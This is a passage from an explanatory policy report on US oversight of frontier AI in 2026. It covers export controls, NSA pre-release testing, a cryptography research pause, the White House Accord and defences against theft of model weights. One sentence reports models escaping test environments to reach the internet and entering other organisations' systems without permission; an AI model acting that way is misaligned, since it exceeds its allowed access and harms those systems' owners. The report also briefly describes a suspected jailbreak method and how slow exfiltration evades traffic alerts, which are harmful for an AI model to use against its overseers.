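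Anthropic said the suspected technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In a demonstration the company reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic test the safeguards for thousands of hours and had found no "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic thought no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that applying the government's apparent standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

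The company had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor, and the government gave little public evidence that it was serious. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, answered questions about the letter at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and named the centre then called CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

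The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a transaction. Such letters are fairly common in the chip trade and normally name particular buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explained. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner. There was no interagency review. Kessler said such a letter did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

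Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the two legal provisions the letter cited. The first is a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, so it fits poorly with a ban on users from Britain or Japan. The second, a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. It is broader but still requires an export.

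Using a model over the internet may not count as an export. The export regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Giving a foreign employee direct access to a model's weights probably qualifies, because the employee could see or copy them. An ordinary user receives only the model's answers, not its weights, design or code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it stated in 2016 that potential access alone to a technology is not a release.

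The department's best reply is that foreign companies can acquire some of the technology through distillation, which Anthropic itself has complained about. A Harvard Law Review essay compared this to ordinary software. With much effort, an engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule excludes the running version. The essay concluded that treating access as a release was "a considerable stretch". The distillation argument would also be hard to confine to two models, since customers can try to distil almost any model that a developer sells.

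The directive quickly drew opposition. Members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June about what the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) described as a significant new application of export powers, and on 23 June the company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in a federal court in Washington. Meanwhile, parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 because of the dispute, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Executive Order 14409 put the NSA in charge of judging such models, so a directive meant to protect national security had interrupted the agency's work.

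The department first allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a licence for either model, ending the restrictions after 18 days (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The withdrawal did not settle whether the department had the power to cut off access.

### How officials have used the framework since August

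On 26 June, while the restrictions on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. The agencies had not yet finished the framework, but this arrangement already resembled it, with officials examining a model and a few partners using it first.

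The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and declined to publish it. It told the large developers that the testing programme would not include open-weight models. Early warning might be most useful for these models, because a developer can restrict a closed model after finding a problem but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. However, some leading open-weight developers are Chinese and would have little reason to submit their models to the NSA.

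Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to the leading developers. He did not name any company or say whether one had handed over an unreleased model. Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating. "Access" could mean anything from an ordinary account on a company's service to a copy running inside a government network. Only some of these would give the agency the early look that the order describes.

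In September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI set the threshold itself, so the announcement does not show that the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model. The government could apply its own test to the same model and reach a different result.

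The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. British officials had tested Fable before its launch, so such a ban would have changed existing practice.

In December, VandeHei (2026) made the strongest claim about how officials use their influence. He reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. The administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", he wrote, in something "like a secret regulatory regime". He did not name any models or specify what power officials had used. If the report is right, officials have gone well beyond the voluntary access the order describes,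 though a company might also have withdrawn a model after a warning it was free to ignore.

### The request to pause cryptography research

Much of the encryption that protects websites, banking and private messages relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, a widely used method, depends on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. Anyone who found a much faster way to solve such a problem could read protected messages. A software patch cannot fix a weakness in the mathematics, so users have to switch to a method based on different mathematics.

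VandeHei reported that from the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the centre then called CAISI that their models were progressing faster than expected on mathematics of this kind. The companies had not broken the encryption in use, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Information, a technology publication, reported that in mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions could break cryptography.

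On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to Faisal's (2026) summary of the article, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The Times cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Three days later VandeHei also wrote that the administration had asked for a pause, and that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

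One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work and use it to break encryption. The request was therefore partly protective, unlike the test in Executive Order 14409. Keeping the work within a small team is a form of the compartmentalisation that RAND's researchers proposed for research know-how.

The NSA had already issued a public warning on 2 December, urging operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, methods designed to resist quantum computers (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The two messages confused even specialists, and Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week. Papers Anthropic had published on 30 November added to the confusion. They covered a theoretical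 attack on the mathematics behind the newer, post-quantum standards, a separate matter from the companies' private findings.

Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lay in the mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect the NIST-approved post-quantum standards, and the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Both companies had promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

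The statement neither confirmed nor denied that the NSA had asked for a pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But they defended the research, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act and that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making the same discovery. They planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

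The government's public reaction was friendly. The White House circulated the statement together with one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the administration's task force on AI. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Clayton called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential". He also said it was critical that the companies act responsibly, citing their voluntary commitment to do so in the White House Accord rather than a legal duty.

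On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a pause request (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Two news organisations had reported a request, but each relied on anonymous sources that readers cannot check. The agency's position may conflict with these accounts less than it seems to, because a request to pause one line of research would not amount to slowing AI in general. It is much better established that the companies found weaknesses and consulted the government about them, since the companies said so themselves.

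No public account gives a legal basis for the reported request. Executive Order 14409 would not have provided one, because its framework covers access to models before release and it contains no procedure for stopping research inside a company. If the request happened as described, the NSA acted on a discovery that a model had helped make, months before anyone might have proposed releasing the model.

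### Is the system voluntary, or is it licensing?

Officials can point to the order's text when they call the system voluntary. Developers choose whether to offer access, and section 3 disclaims any power to require a licence. Some outside experts prefer this design. Kit Conklin, writing in the Atlantic Council's collection, thought it would let the government study dangerous abilities without slowing American companies in their competition with China.

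Critics pay more attention to what could happen to a company that refuses. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, called the framework "voluntary" in name only, citing the June letter to Anthropic, OpenAI's limited preview two weeks later and the reported green light in July. Conner, who also wrote the October Lawfare article, argued that these steps together worked as a licensing regime, although Congress had never passed a law to create one.

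Kessler's testimony supports part of the argument. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway, S&P Global reported. A company that risks an export order by staying out is less free to refuse than the original order's text suggests.

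The June letter is weaker evidence that the administration punishes companies for refusing to take part, because Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable's safeguards before the launch and the August framework did not yet exist. OpenAI's case more closely resembles licensing, because the company delayed a public launch at the government's request and went ahead after the government reportedly approved. But a request that a company accepts is legally different from a ban, and no developer has publicly tested what would happen if it refused.

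Critics also worry that officials could treat companies unequally. The Center for American Progress imagined a president who held back one developer's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. The administration was already in a separate legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to relax limits on military uses of its models. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies. General rules would make it easier to see whether officials had treated two companies alike.

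Several critics accept that a government may sometimes need to block a model. Anthropic wrote that the government should have this power under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It even conceded that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate. These critics disagree with the administration mainly about who should hold the power and what its limits should be.

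The FRONTIER Act, which reached Congress in the summer of 2026, is a proposed civilian alternative. The Center for American Progress described it and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of the present system's problems. Unlike an executive order, a statute could give officials a clear power to restrict a model without stretching export law, and give developers the right to challenge a decision in court.

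There is a reasonable case for putting a civilian agency in charge. The centre at NIST had led government evaluations of AI's national security risks, including hacking, before the order gave the hacking evaluations to the NSA. deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues warned that the two tracks could leave companies unsure which agency to work with. The NSA also may not be the best judge of who else should have a model's hacking abilities, or when, because it gains from those abilities itself. It breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and current and former officials told the New York Times that it was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

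The main argument for the NSA is its expertise. VandeHei called it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the leading models and deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. The civilian centre's small budget makes that hard to dispute for now. Congress could still have the NSA run the classified tests and a civilian official decide what to do about the results.

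## What could government involvement consist of?

Government involvement in AI security can range from publishing advice to developing the most advanced models within government. The United States mostly uses the lighter forms. The White House's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), of 5 June 2026, offers help to companies that want it and does not create a government project to build frontier AI. Defence contracts are the government's main means of requiring security measures from a developer.

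### The options, from lightest to heaviest

| Option | What a company could not arrange alone | Main cost | Legal basis in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published advice | Lessons from secret intelligence and from attacks on other organisations | Attackers may read it too | Section 6601 |
| Shared threat intelligence | Warning that a particular foreign service is targeting it | Risk of exposing the source | Memorandum 11, section 4(c) |
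| Joint tests of defences | Testers with the skills of a state attacker | The government learns the company's weaknesses | Section 4(c), with the company's consent |
| Help with vetting staff | Checks against intelligence files | Slower hiring, less privacy, loss of some foreign researchers | Section 4(c), and clearance rules for classified work |
| Security conditions in contracts | Assurance that rival suppliers must bear the same expense | Higher prices, fewer suppliers | Section 1513, and the government's general power to set terms |
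| Government-built secure facilities | Sites with military guards and defences against spies | Heavy public spending, slower work | Section 4(b), if Congress provides the money |
| A project run inside government | State control over staff, secrets and research plans | Concentrated power, alarm among rivals | Probably a new law |

A government can combine these options, and the more extensive ones usually require the less extensive ones too. For example, a secure facility offers little protection if nobody has vetted its staff.

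The legal basis for several options is fairly weak. Memorandum 11 sets out how agencies should use powers and money they already have, and it places no duties on companies that do not work for the government. A later president could withdraw it, as President Trump withdrew Memorandum 25.

### Help for willing companies

Section 4(c) of Memorandum 11 gave the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The aim is to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The partnerships may include:

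- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which specialists attack AI systems to find their weaknesses (red-teaming)
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and digital security at data centres
- technical support like that which the government gives defence contractors

The officials had to develop partnerships, but they can choose what to offer, and companies can decline. Technical support may matter most to developers with few government customers. The NSA centre's stated mission focuses on government networks and defence suppliers, but section 4(c) lets it help other AI companies in much the same way.

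Shared intelligence could help developers prevent attacks. Suppose the NSA learns that a foreign service has bought an unknown flaw in the software that manages a developer's rented servers. A warning would let the developer or its cloud provider fix the flaw before anyone used it. But if the company acted on the exact details at once, the foreign service might work out how the NSA had learned of its purchase. The agency may therefore remove details or delay the warning, which makes the warning less useful.

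Joint exercises test how hard a model is to steal, whereas the tests under Executive Order 14409 measure what a model can do. Private testers can carry out many of the same attacks, but they rarely have the tools or experience of a state intelligence service. The government needs permission to run a joint exercise because federal law makes it a crime to break into a computer without authorisation. A developer that rents its servers cannot give that permission alone, since the exercise would also involve the cloud provider's machines.

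The results would reveal the company's weak points. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the June executive order requires terms on nondisclosure, use and intellectual property for early access to models. Section 4(c) contains no such terms, so a company would have to negotiate them.

A company lacks the state's powers most clearly when vetting staff. An employer can check references and criminal records but cannot search intelligence files for contacts with a foreign service. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors, but lets the federal government test the staff of some defence and intelligence contractors. This exception may be of little use, because the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, concluded in 2003 that polygraphs were not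 accurate enough to justify relying on them to screen employees.

An American employer generally may not reject a refugee or a recent permanent resident for not being a citizen, unless a law or government contract requires citizenship. Government involvement could therefore let a developer apply stricter rules, but the developer might lose researchers it needs. Security clearances would not easily solve the problem, because the government grants them only to people who need classified information, and most commercial AI research is unclassified. The memorandum mentions "assisting with personnel vetting" but does not specify which employees officials would check, or what a company should do about someone who fails.

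### Contract terms and baseline practices

A contract lets the government require security measures of one supplier without regulating a whole industry. A supplier that refuses loses the business, which gives the Defense Department some influence over the leading developers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* reported that in May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks. Those agreements do not necessarily cover the data centres where the companies train their next models.

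Memorandum 11 uses contracts largely to protect the government from its suppliers. Under section 2(c), agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that military and intelligence staff depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Section 3(b), which also covers subcontractors, directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency can make an exception for up to a year and must report it to the White House within 30 days.

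These provisions could also help against theft, because section 2(c) calls for testing and other measures to protect the confidentiality of the AI that agencies use. An agency might cite these provisions to drop a supplier that repeatedly lost control of sensitive files. But a penalty that depends on repeated conduct would probably come too late to protect model weights from theft.

Section 5(e) is more directly about security standards. It gave the Director of National Intelligence, the defence secretary and the NSA's director 120 days to write a joint strategy and guidance that "establishes baseline AI security practices". The baseline is for the "national security enterprise", which the memorandum defines as the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. The stated purpose is to protect "America's most critical AI systems", which could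 easily include a commercial developer's best model, but a private developer would have to follow the practices only if an agency wrote them into its contract.

A separate provision, section 5(f), requires standard methods for testing AI used in national security, including ways to verify that high-security systems meet their requirements. If agencies carry out both provisions well, they will have a common standard and a way to check compliance with it. Companies could adopt the standard and the checks voluntarily, and a future law could make them mandatory.

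The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* directs the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, to set baseline cybersecurity requirements for all national security systems. The requirements would apply to AI running on these systems, but they do not replace the AI strategy that section 5(e) requires.

### Government-built secure facilities

Section 4(b) of the memorandum gave the president's science adviser and the budget director 90 days to plan how national security agencies would get enough computing power. The plan should include "advanced AI computing facilities" with "appropriate high security requirements", and a range for testing AI. The section uses the word "commissioning", so a private company might build or run the facilities for the government. The work is subject to funding from Congress.

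The state can put a data centre on a military base or at a national laboratory, surround it with armed guards and shield its rooms against eavesdropping. It can also design the building for a single purpose, such as running finished models. RAND has found that such a facility is easier to secure than one where researchers change the code every day.

A secure government facility does not protect copies kept elsewhere. Suppose a thief has a 10 per cent chance of stealing a model from its developer in a given year, and the developer places a second copy in a government facility where the chance is 1 per cent. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft rises to 1 − (0.90 × 0.99), or 10.9 per cent. The facility lowers the risk only if the developer removes the less secure copy, which for an unreleased model would mean training it in the facility too.

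Section 4(b) does not offer commercial developers that option, since the facilities are for the government's own work. Section 4(f) may increase the number of copies, because it orders agencies to start exchanges of AI data and models that staff can reach from several protected networks.

If a later plan invited developers in, each would have to decide whether to trust a building shared with competitors. Staff would have less freedom to work remotely, install new software and talk to outside researchers. Those restrictions would slow research, but a developer might accept them for one exceptionally dangerous model and keep the rest of its work in ordinary offices.

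### What agencies had delivered by December 2026

The computing plan in section 4(b) was due by 3 September 2026, and the company partnerships and baseline practices were due by 3 October. The clearest public evidence of progress is on the partnerships. On 8 December the NSA said it was collaborating with AI companies against foreign threats, as section 4(c) asked. The statement does not establish when the work began or what kinds of help the companies receive. The NSA, CISA and the FBI had also published their advisory on distillation in September, the only attack method section 4(c) names.

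The computing plan and the baseline practices are harder to assess from outside. Section 4(b) does not require anyone to publish the plan. Under section 5(e), agencies must send their strategy to four senior White House officials for review "prior to publication", but the memorandum sets no date for publication. The agencies could have met both deadlines without releasing anything, so the lack of a public document would not show whether they were late.

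### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge about the safety of frontier models. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The two-page document commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four "layers of controls and audits":

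- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends)
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives the reports

The Accord's internal controls do not expressly cover theft. According to the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), they concern "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Here "cybersecurity" means the danger that a model will attack other people's computers. The Accord's four layers contain no commitment to guard model weights,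 research methods or data centres.

Recent incidents help explain this focus. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Some controls could help prevent both such incidents and theft. For example, limiting outgoing network traffic makes it harder for a model to get out and for a thief to copy it. But an auditor who checked only the controls in the Accord could approve a company whose weights were poorly protected.

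Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud providers, did not sign the Accord. Even if the signatories decided to treat theft as one of its "areas", the pledge would not cover these companies, which run many of the data centers that store AI models.

The Accord contained no deadlines, but officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on several. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" for a board committee to meet and review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

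The White House again described the controls in terms of a model's behaviour. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes its statement that the controls are meant to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" and to prevent unexpected access to other systems. The companies could still add protection against theft when they write their minimum standards in January.

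The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the Accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run the working group on the Accord. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), so its 120 days to advise on AI policy end on 12 February 2027. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks to critical infrastructure, on biosecurity, and on control of models. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

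Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the Accord "a start", and its text states that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time.

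The accord may change little in practice for now. Deutscher (2026) pointed out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already followed several of the practices. The pledge to hire outside auditors could matter most if the auditors later examine security, because outsiders cannot currently compare how well developers protect their models.

### Should the government run the project itself?

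To run an AI project itself, the government could set up its own laboratory, buy a developer, or bring several companies together under contract. H.R. 3919 would have had the NSA describe such a project. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the secret effort that built the first atomic bombs. The programme's main goal was to reach artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, before China did, and security against theft was secondary.

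The president could not take over a private developer on his own authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the leading AI companies would be extremely expensive. A voluntary project would raise fewer legal problems but would still need money from Congress. Memorandum 11 is much narrower and lets agencies develop AI internally where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.

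Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes one of the best-known cases for a government AI project. He expected one to emerge by 2027 or 2028, probably through a partnership with the leading companies. His main security argument was that no start-up could withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence. The government could move the core researchers to a secure site, vet them and prosecute leaks, and it has long experience of protecting secret programmes.

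Even a secret government project can leak. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought suggested that a single project might be easier to defend because it would have fewer sites and more government help. But they considered the overall effect on security unclear, because a single project would also be a more valuable target and creating it might lead rivals to try harder to steal from it.

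The effect on the speed of research is also uncertain. Compartments, clearances and isolated networks would slow researchers down, and some would probably refuse to work under those conditions. But a joint project could combine several companies' chips for one training run and avoid duplicate experiments. Supporters can also argue that a slower project with good security is better than a faster one whose results a rival steals. That argument depends on the security working. A merger would also reduce competition between developers, which may drive some of the progress the merger is meant to protect.

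Hadshar and Davidson worried most that a single project would concentrate power. Competing developers limit one another, because customers can leave and no single company controls all the best models. A single project would remove much of that competition and give its leaders abilities that nobody else had. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argued that advanced AI could make it easier for a small group to seize power, since leaders would need fewer soldiers and officials to cooperate.

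Aschenbrenner replies that private control also concentrates power. He would rather have very powerful AI controlled by elected leaders, courts and an established chain of command than by the head of a company. This is a serious argument, but those institutions can check a project only if they know what it is doing. A secret programme might brief a few members of Congress and almost no judges, so its designers would need to build in outside oversight from the start.

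The other major objection concerns foreign rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that China would respond if the United States tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. China might spy on the project, sabotage it or threaten force, and a huge data centre would be difficult to hide from satellites. The paper favoured a system of deterrence, in which each side knows that the other could disrupt a dangerous bid for dominance.

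Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expected China to compete whether or not Washington ran a project, and thought a secure American lead would help the United States negotiate limits. Neither side can test its prediction in advance. According to the NSA, foreign intelligence services are already targeting private AI companies, so keeping development private has not prevented hostile attention. But an openly declared race for dominance could make sabotage more likely.

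Much of the security Aschenbrenner wants does not depend on government ownership. A private developer could train its most dangerous model at a government-secured site, with vetted staff and intelligence support, while competing companies continued to develop their own models. This would cost less and concentrate less power than a single national project. But it would require more from the government than Memorandum 11 currently offers, because someone would have to decide which models needed such a site and who would pay for it.

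## How are thefts and other incidents detected and answered?

A developer can detect a theft by looking for unusual activity, such as a large data transfer at night or an account opening files its owner never uses. It then has to shut the thief out, find out what was taken and decide whom to tell. As of December 2026, whom to tell is mostly up to the company, because the federal reporting rule for critical infrastructure is unfinished and California's law on AI incidents covers the theft of model weights only if it leads to injury or death.

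### The five functions at an AI developer

For an AI developer, the five functions named in section 6601 mean roughly the following.

| Function | Against theft | Against sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | List every copy of the weights and everyone who can reach one | List the machines, suppliers and data that a training run depends on |
| Protect | Encrypt the weights, limit access, cap outgoing traffic | Check software updates and training data before using them |
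| Detect | Watch traffic, access logs, staff and customer accounts | Compare files with known good copies, investigate unexplained faults |
| Respond | Cut off the thief, preserve evidence, call investigators | Isolate the damaged machines, stop the run |
| Recover | Assess the damage, pursue the thief, warn others | Go back to an earlier saved version and restart |

A gap in one function weakens the later ones. For example, if a developer loses track of a copy of its model weights, nobody will monitor who opens it.

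Rented computers make attacks harder to detect and respond to, because the developer, the cloud provider and the building's operator may each see only part of an attack. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May with more than 400 participants. NIST's summary, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists matters that still need to be clarified, including evidence collection, information sharing, and the division of responsibilities between developers, the companies that deploy their models, and users.

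### Detecting a theft

A thief who copies weights over a network has to send far more data than most employees ever do. A monitor at the edge of the network can measure the outgoing data, record where it goes and raise an alert when the amount is abnormal.

A thief can avoid triggering a daily limit on outgoing data by copying a model slowly. Suppose a group of machines sends out an average of 200 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual variation) of 20 gigabytes, and an alert is set at 300 gigabytes. A thief who takes 50 gigabytes a day needs 20 days to copy a one-terabyte model and has about an 88 per cent chance of never triggering the alert.

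Adding up the traffic over several days works better than a daily alert. If the days vary independently, the variation in the total grows only with the square root of the number of days. After four days the thief has taken 200 gigabytes, only a fifth of the model, while a four-day total normally varies by 40 gigabytes. The excess is then five times the usual variation, which is the margin the daily alert required.

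Real network traffic is irregular. A product launch can double it overnight, and engineers who get false alarms every week may raise the limit that triggers them. Most traffic is also encrypted, so the monitor shows how much data left and where it went, but not what it contained. It does not detect a drive carried out in a bag, and a document describing a research method is too small to stand out.

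Access logs record which account opened which file, when and from which machine. They can reveal a theft before any data leaves, for example if an account that normally runs tests starts reading the whole weights file. A developer can also plant a decoy, a file with a tempting name that nobody needs for work, and treat any attempt to open it as suspicious.

A log identifies an account rather than a person, so a thief using an engineer's password appears in it as the engineer. An intruder with an administrator's powers may be able to delete log entries, so security teams send a second copy to a system that ordinary administrators cannot change. Logs of opened files also don't record a technician tapping the hardware while the model is running.

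Employers can watch staff for warning signs such as large downloads, undeclared outside jobs or unexplained travel, but an insider can go unnoticed for more than a year. According to Linwei Ding's 2024 indictment, he began uploading Google's files in May 2022, and Google first detected an upload in December 2023. While he was in China that month, a colleague allegedly scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he were at work.

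Staff monitoring also produces many false suspicions, because thieves are rare. Suppose one of 1,000 employees is stealing, and the monitoring flags 90 per cent of thieves and 2 per cent of honest people. It will flag about 20 honest employees and probably the thief, so anyone it flags has only about a 4 per cent chance of being guilty. An employer that treated every flag as an accusation would wrong many honest employees, and those with family abroad might suffer most.

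Another reason distillation is hard to detect is that the distiller uses the same public interface as paying customers. A single account rarely stands out, so developers look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details, similar prompts or a simultaneous switch to a new model. The roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, a number a busy programmer could easily reach. A usage limit low enough to stop them would also stop many honest customers, and it would not stop a company from buying transcripts from data vendors.

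### Responding before the thief has finished

Defenders can have very little time to respond. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide from December 2026, collects figures from security firms. One firm found that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. In the fastest quarter of the break-ins that another firm investigated, data theft began within 72 minutes. If the thief then needed 2.2 hours to copy a one-terabyte model over a fast connection, the whole theft would take less than three and a half hours.

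These figures come from break-ins at all kinds of organisations. A foreign intelligence service may work much more slowly to avoid notice, which gives defenders more time but fewer obvious signs.

The FBI recommends that organisations settle approvals before any warning arrives. An organisation should decide which protections act automatically, who can act without waiting for approval, and which decisions stay with the person responsible for the service. At an AI developer, an automated system might block an abnormal transfer and an engineer on night duty might cancel a stolen password, while only a senior executive could stop a training run.

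Stopping a run is expensive, but losing a model could cost far more. Suppose a run uses 60,000 chips at $2 an hour each. A six-hour stop would then cost $720,000. If the stop would prevent a theft that would cost the company $1 billion, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that a theft is under way exceeds 0.072 per cent, or about 1 in 1,400. This calculation excludes harm to the country, which the company does not bear, so a government would want the company to stop at an even lower probability.

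Responders also have to preserve evidence. Restarting a machine clears its memory, which may hold the only trace of the intruder's program. In an ordinary espionage case, investigators sometimes let a spy continue for a while to learn who he is and what he wants, but this is too risky when he is copying model weights.

### After the weights are gone

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, so after sabotage they can return to the last one from before the attack. To check whether a file has been altered, they can also compare its hash, a short code computed from its contents, with an earlier record, because changing even one weight changes the hash. Finding out when the attack began is harder, especially if someone poisoned the training data months earlier.

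A developer cannot stop a thief from using a stolen model, because the copy runs on the thief's own machines. New passwords close the route the thief used but do not disable the copy. When Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, the company sent takedown requests to websites that hosted it, but people had already downloaded it. The main exception is a model stolen as an encrypted file without the key, because the thief cannot run it.

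The victim first assesses the damage. Investigators try to find out which version of the model the thief took, whether the copy is complete, and whether the thief also took the key, the code and the model's design. The answers affect what defenders should do next. If the stolen model is good at hacking, the developer can use its own copy to look for software flaws the thief is likely to find, and report them to the software's owners.

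Prosecution works best against a thief the police can arrest. Prosecutors could try Ding because he lived in California, but the five Chinese military officers whom the United States charged with hacking American companies in 2014 have never appeared in an American court. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 allows up to 15 years in prison for stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government, and up to 10 for ordinary trade-secret theft. Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took "reasonable measures" to protect it, so poor security can also make a theft harder to prosecute.

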